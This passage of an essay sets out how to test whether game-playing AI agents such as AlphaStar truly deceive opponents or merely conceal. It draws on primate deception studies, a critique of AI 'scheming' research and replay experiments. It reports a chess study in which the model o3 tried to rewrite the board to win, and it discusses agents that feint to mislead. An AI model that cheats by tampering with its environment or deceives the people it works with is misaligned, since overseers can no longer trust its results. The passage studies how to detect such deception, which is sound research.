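| Concealment | A female baboon takes 20 minutes to edge two metres to a spot behind a rock, where the leader can't see her grooming another male |
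| Distraction | A baboon facing attack stands up and stares across the valley, and its pursuers stop to look |
| Creating an image | A chimpanzee with a hurt hand limps only where his rival can see him |
| Using a third animal | A young baboon screams as if under attack, and an adult male drives another baboon off her food |
| Deflection | A macaque that notices a higher-ranking male close behind him turns on a female nearby, and the male joins the chase |

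So their "tactical deception" includes hiding. Most of the examples in the other rows add false evidence.

Whiten and Byrne also asked what each record could rule out. The female baboon adjusted her posture to what the leader could see rather than what she herself could see, and a simple habit doesn't easily explain that. A chimpanzee that dropped his hands over his erection when an older male appeared may just have learned to put his hands there. In a commentary published with the paper, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett suggested looking for a result that an animal brings about by many different movements, in response to many different clues. By that standard, AlphaStar's use of eight soldiers would be better evidence of deception if AlphaStar also drew defenders away with transports and hallucinated units, on several maps.

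Observers also need to know how often an animal does the same thing innocently. One gorilla built six nests in about 40 minutes, each closer to an infant she wanted to reach, but gorillas like her may usually build six nests. Whiten and Byrne accept that no single observation is conclusive, and that observers must record the innocent versions of an act along with the suspicious ones. The primatologist Irwin Bernstein, quoted by Courtland, was harsher, writing that "the plural of 'anecdote' is not 'data'." Byrne replied that deception is rare and subtle, and that experienced observers had made these records.

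Both had a point about wild baboons, but a researcher studying a game agent can avoid the dilemma by saving a game just before a suspicious move and replaying it thousands of times.

### A warning from ape language research

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lessons from a Chimp* that research on AI "scheming", which means covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals, repeats mistakes made in the 1960s and 1970s, when researchers tried to teach apes sign language. The chimpanzee Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, but nobody worked out how often such pairs of signs would come up by chance. When the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded and counted everything his own chimpanzee signed, he found that the trainers had been prompting it without realizing.

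Most of the examples Summerfield and colleagues discuss involve language models, but one closely resembles the StarCraft case. Researchers had models play chess against a powerful program and counted how often they cheated. The model o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games, which Summerfield and colleagues accept as cheating. But the researchers also counted unexpected moves as cheating, on the grounds that the model might be trying to confuse its opponent. It might also have been playing badly, just as AlphaStar's soldiers might have wandered off.

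Summerfield and colleagues want evidence that a deceiver misleads another agent while privately keeping an accurate representation of the facts. In these games, the accurate representation is usually easy to show because the agent receives the position of its own army as input, but it is harder to show that the agent misled another.

They also anticipate the objection that anecdotes are good enough when the worst case is serious. They reply that when a tennis player calls a good serve out, that one call can't show whether he cheats or made a mistake. This is right about habits, but a single case can still prove that something is possible. DeepNash's Scout drew out the Spy at least once, which is worth knowing even if we don't know how often it happens.

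Their advice to avoid mentalistic language is harder to follow, since nearly every definition of deception mentions a belief. A better rule would be to say how to measure the belief. The 2025 survey *AI Deception* offers a suitable definition, in which a signal leads the receiver to a belief that doesn't match the sender's, the receiver acts reasonably on that belief, and the sender gains or could gain from the action. The definition doesn't require intention, and an experimenter can block each step to see what happens.

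Labels alone won't tell concealment from deception. Ahn and colleagues used Whiten and Byrne's classes, among others, to sort the imposters' behavior in their Minecraft game into 23 kinds of deceptive act. It helped that each imposter wrote a private line giving the purpose of many of its actions, which nobody has for AlphaStar.

### Routes that hide a goal and routes that fake one

Research on deceptive path-planning quantifies the difference between hiding and misleading. A planner picks a route while an observer tries to guess the destination. *Online Learning of Deceptive Policies under Intermittent Observation* (Puthumanaillam, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2025) describes planners that can either conceal the true goal or advertise a decoy. Masters and Sardina (2017) call keeping the goal ambiguous "dissimulation" and pointing to a false goal "simulation".

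In a made-up example, an army stands on a grid of roads. One base is four blocks west and four blocks north of it, and another is four blocks east and four blocks north. The army is going to the east base. The observer starts by giving both bases equal weight and assumes that armies dislike detours. For each base, it counts the extra blocks that the route so far would add to an army's trip there, and halves that base's weight for each extra block.

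The army could march four blocks north and then four east. This is as short as any route, and the first four blocks suit both bases equally well, so during them the observer still gives each base a probability of one half.

It could also go two blocks west, four north and then six east. After the first two blocks, an army bound for the west base has made no detour, while one bound for the east base has added four blocks. The observer's probability of west is now

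1 / (1 + (1/2)⁴) ≈ 0.94,

and it stays there until the army turns east. In Skyrms's measure, the observer has lost about 3.1 bits about the true target. On the direct route it had lost none.

Planners also use the "last deceptive point", which is roughly the last place on a route where the true goal isn't yet the observer's best guess. On both routes, this is the junction four blocks short of the east base, so the decoy route gives the defenders as much warning as the direct one. Its four extra blocks are worth it only if the defenders have already moved west. This is a good reason to measure what defenders do as well as what they could infer.

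These figures depend entirely on the imagined observer, and one that had seen this commander double back before would reason differently. Puthumanaillam and colleagues note that planning methods typically assume a known model and more or less continuous observation. They also list newer systems that learn by reinforcement to keep their goals ambiguous, but the designers of those systems built them to deceive. For an agent trained by self-play, the estimate has to come from its actual opponent.

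### A test for game agents

This proposed experiment combines controls from animal research with others that are possible only in software. It again examines AlphaStar's suspicious move, in which eight soldiers approach the north base, the defenders go north, and the main army attacks the south.

The experimenter saves the game before the eight soldiers set out north, then replays it with changes to what the defender sees. In one version, she removes the soldiers from the defender's view but leaves them on the map. If they were a feint, the defender's troops should now stay where they are, and the southern attack should do worse. In another version, the defender sees both the soldiers and the main army. A feint should fail here too, because the defender can see where the real attack is coming from. If the army were only hiding, with no soldiers sent north, only the second change would affect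 it.

A network may also behave strangely just because its input is unusual. To control for this, the experimenter should delete eight soldiers who aren't doing anything important and check that the defence doesn't change.

**She tests the agent against an opponent that ignores displays.** She trains a new defender in games where small forces appear at random, regardless of where the main attack falls. The defender sees these forces and fights them if they do damage, but it learns not to use them to predict the main attack. A feint should gain nothing against it. A raid like MaNa's would still work, because his Immortals really were attacking the base.

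The experimenter can try to measure what the defender believes. She trains a second network, like the one built for Ataraxos, to use the defender's memory to predict where the main attack will come. She then compares its predictions in replays with and without the soldiers. A feint should lower the predicted probability of an attack in the south. She also needs to check that the defender acts on this estimate, because Hendricks and McAfee's defenders follow a feint that hasn't changed their beliefs. If she can find where the memory stores the estimate, she can replace it with the one from the replay without soldiers and see whether the defender's army still goes north.

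If the defenders go north but their estimate hasn't moved, the soldiers haven't given them a false belief.

The experiment should separate the display's direct effect on the agent's win rate from its effect through the defender's reaction. Suppose the agent wins 54% of its games against the ordinary defender when it sends the soldiers out, and 50% when the experimenter keeps them at home. Against a defender that ignores displays, it wins 48% with the soldiers out and 50% with them at home. Sending them out then directly lowers the win rate by two percentage points, while the ordinary defender's reaction raises it by about six. If sending them out had also raised the win rate by four points against the defender that ignores displays, harassment would be enough to explain the behavior. With 10,000 games in each condition, the standard error of each comparison is about 0.7 points, so differences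 of this size would be easy to detect.

**Retraining without the chance to mislead.** The other tests show what a finished agent's move does. To find out why training kept the move, the experimenter has to train new agents against opponents that always know where the main army is. If small forces still go north as often as before, misleading the defenders wasn't the reason training kept the move. For an agent like AlphaStar, some runs should also remove the penalty for departing from human play. Each setup needs several runs because training results vary by chance.

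The same tests apply to hide-and-seek, where the experimenter would remove the boxes or the locking from the seekers' view, or give the seekers every hider's position. The table shows the result to expect if each tactic works as its name suggests.

| Test | Locked ramp | Fort | Hidden army | Feint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete what the agent shows | Still works | Still works | Nothing to delete | Fails |
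| Reveal what the agent hides | Still works | Still works | Fails | Fails |
| Opponent ignores displays | Still works | Still works | Still works | Fails |
| Opponent's belief | Correct about the ramp | Correct about where the hiders are | Uncertain | Moves toward the wrong site |
| Value if beliefs don't change | High | High | Little | None, or a loss |
| Retrain with the truth always visible | Comes back | Comes back | Disappears | Disappears |

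The prediction about forts is the most likely to be wrong. If forts became much less useful once the seekers were told the hiders' locations, that would mean forts conceal more than the published results suggest.

### Which of these tests have researchers run?

Researchers have run parts of this experiment on self-play agents, mostly for other reasons. They have made the most progress on reading beliefs, which they have done to some extent for Ataraxos, the Generals.io agent and the hide-and-seek agents. None of them tested the belief estimates with false evidence.

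Researchers often retrain agents too, but with other changes. DeepMind retrained AlphaStar without human data and with different action limits, and OpenAI retrained its hiders with food in the arena. Aitchison and colleagues came closer when they trained red players with and without a bonus for deception, but the players without the bonus could still mislead. Liu and Peng's results for boxers with built-in feints are evidence about the value of a feint, but not about whether it fooled anyone.

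The published accounts of the hide-and-seek agents, AlphaStar, DeepNash and Ataraxos describe no test in which an opponent was blind to a display or had learned to ignore it. Someone may have tried such a test on another agent. It would take little compute compared with retraining AlphaStar. The Generals.io agent would be a convenient subject, because it plays under fog of war and researchers can already partly read its estimate of the enemy's position.
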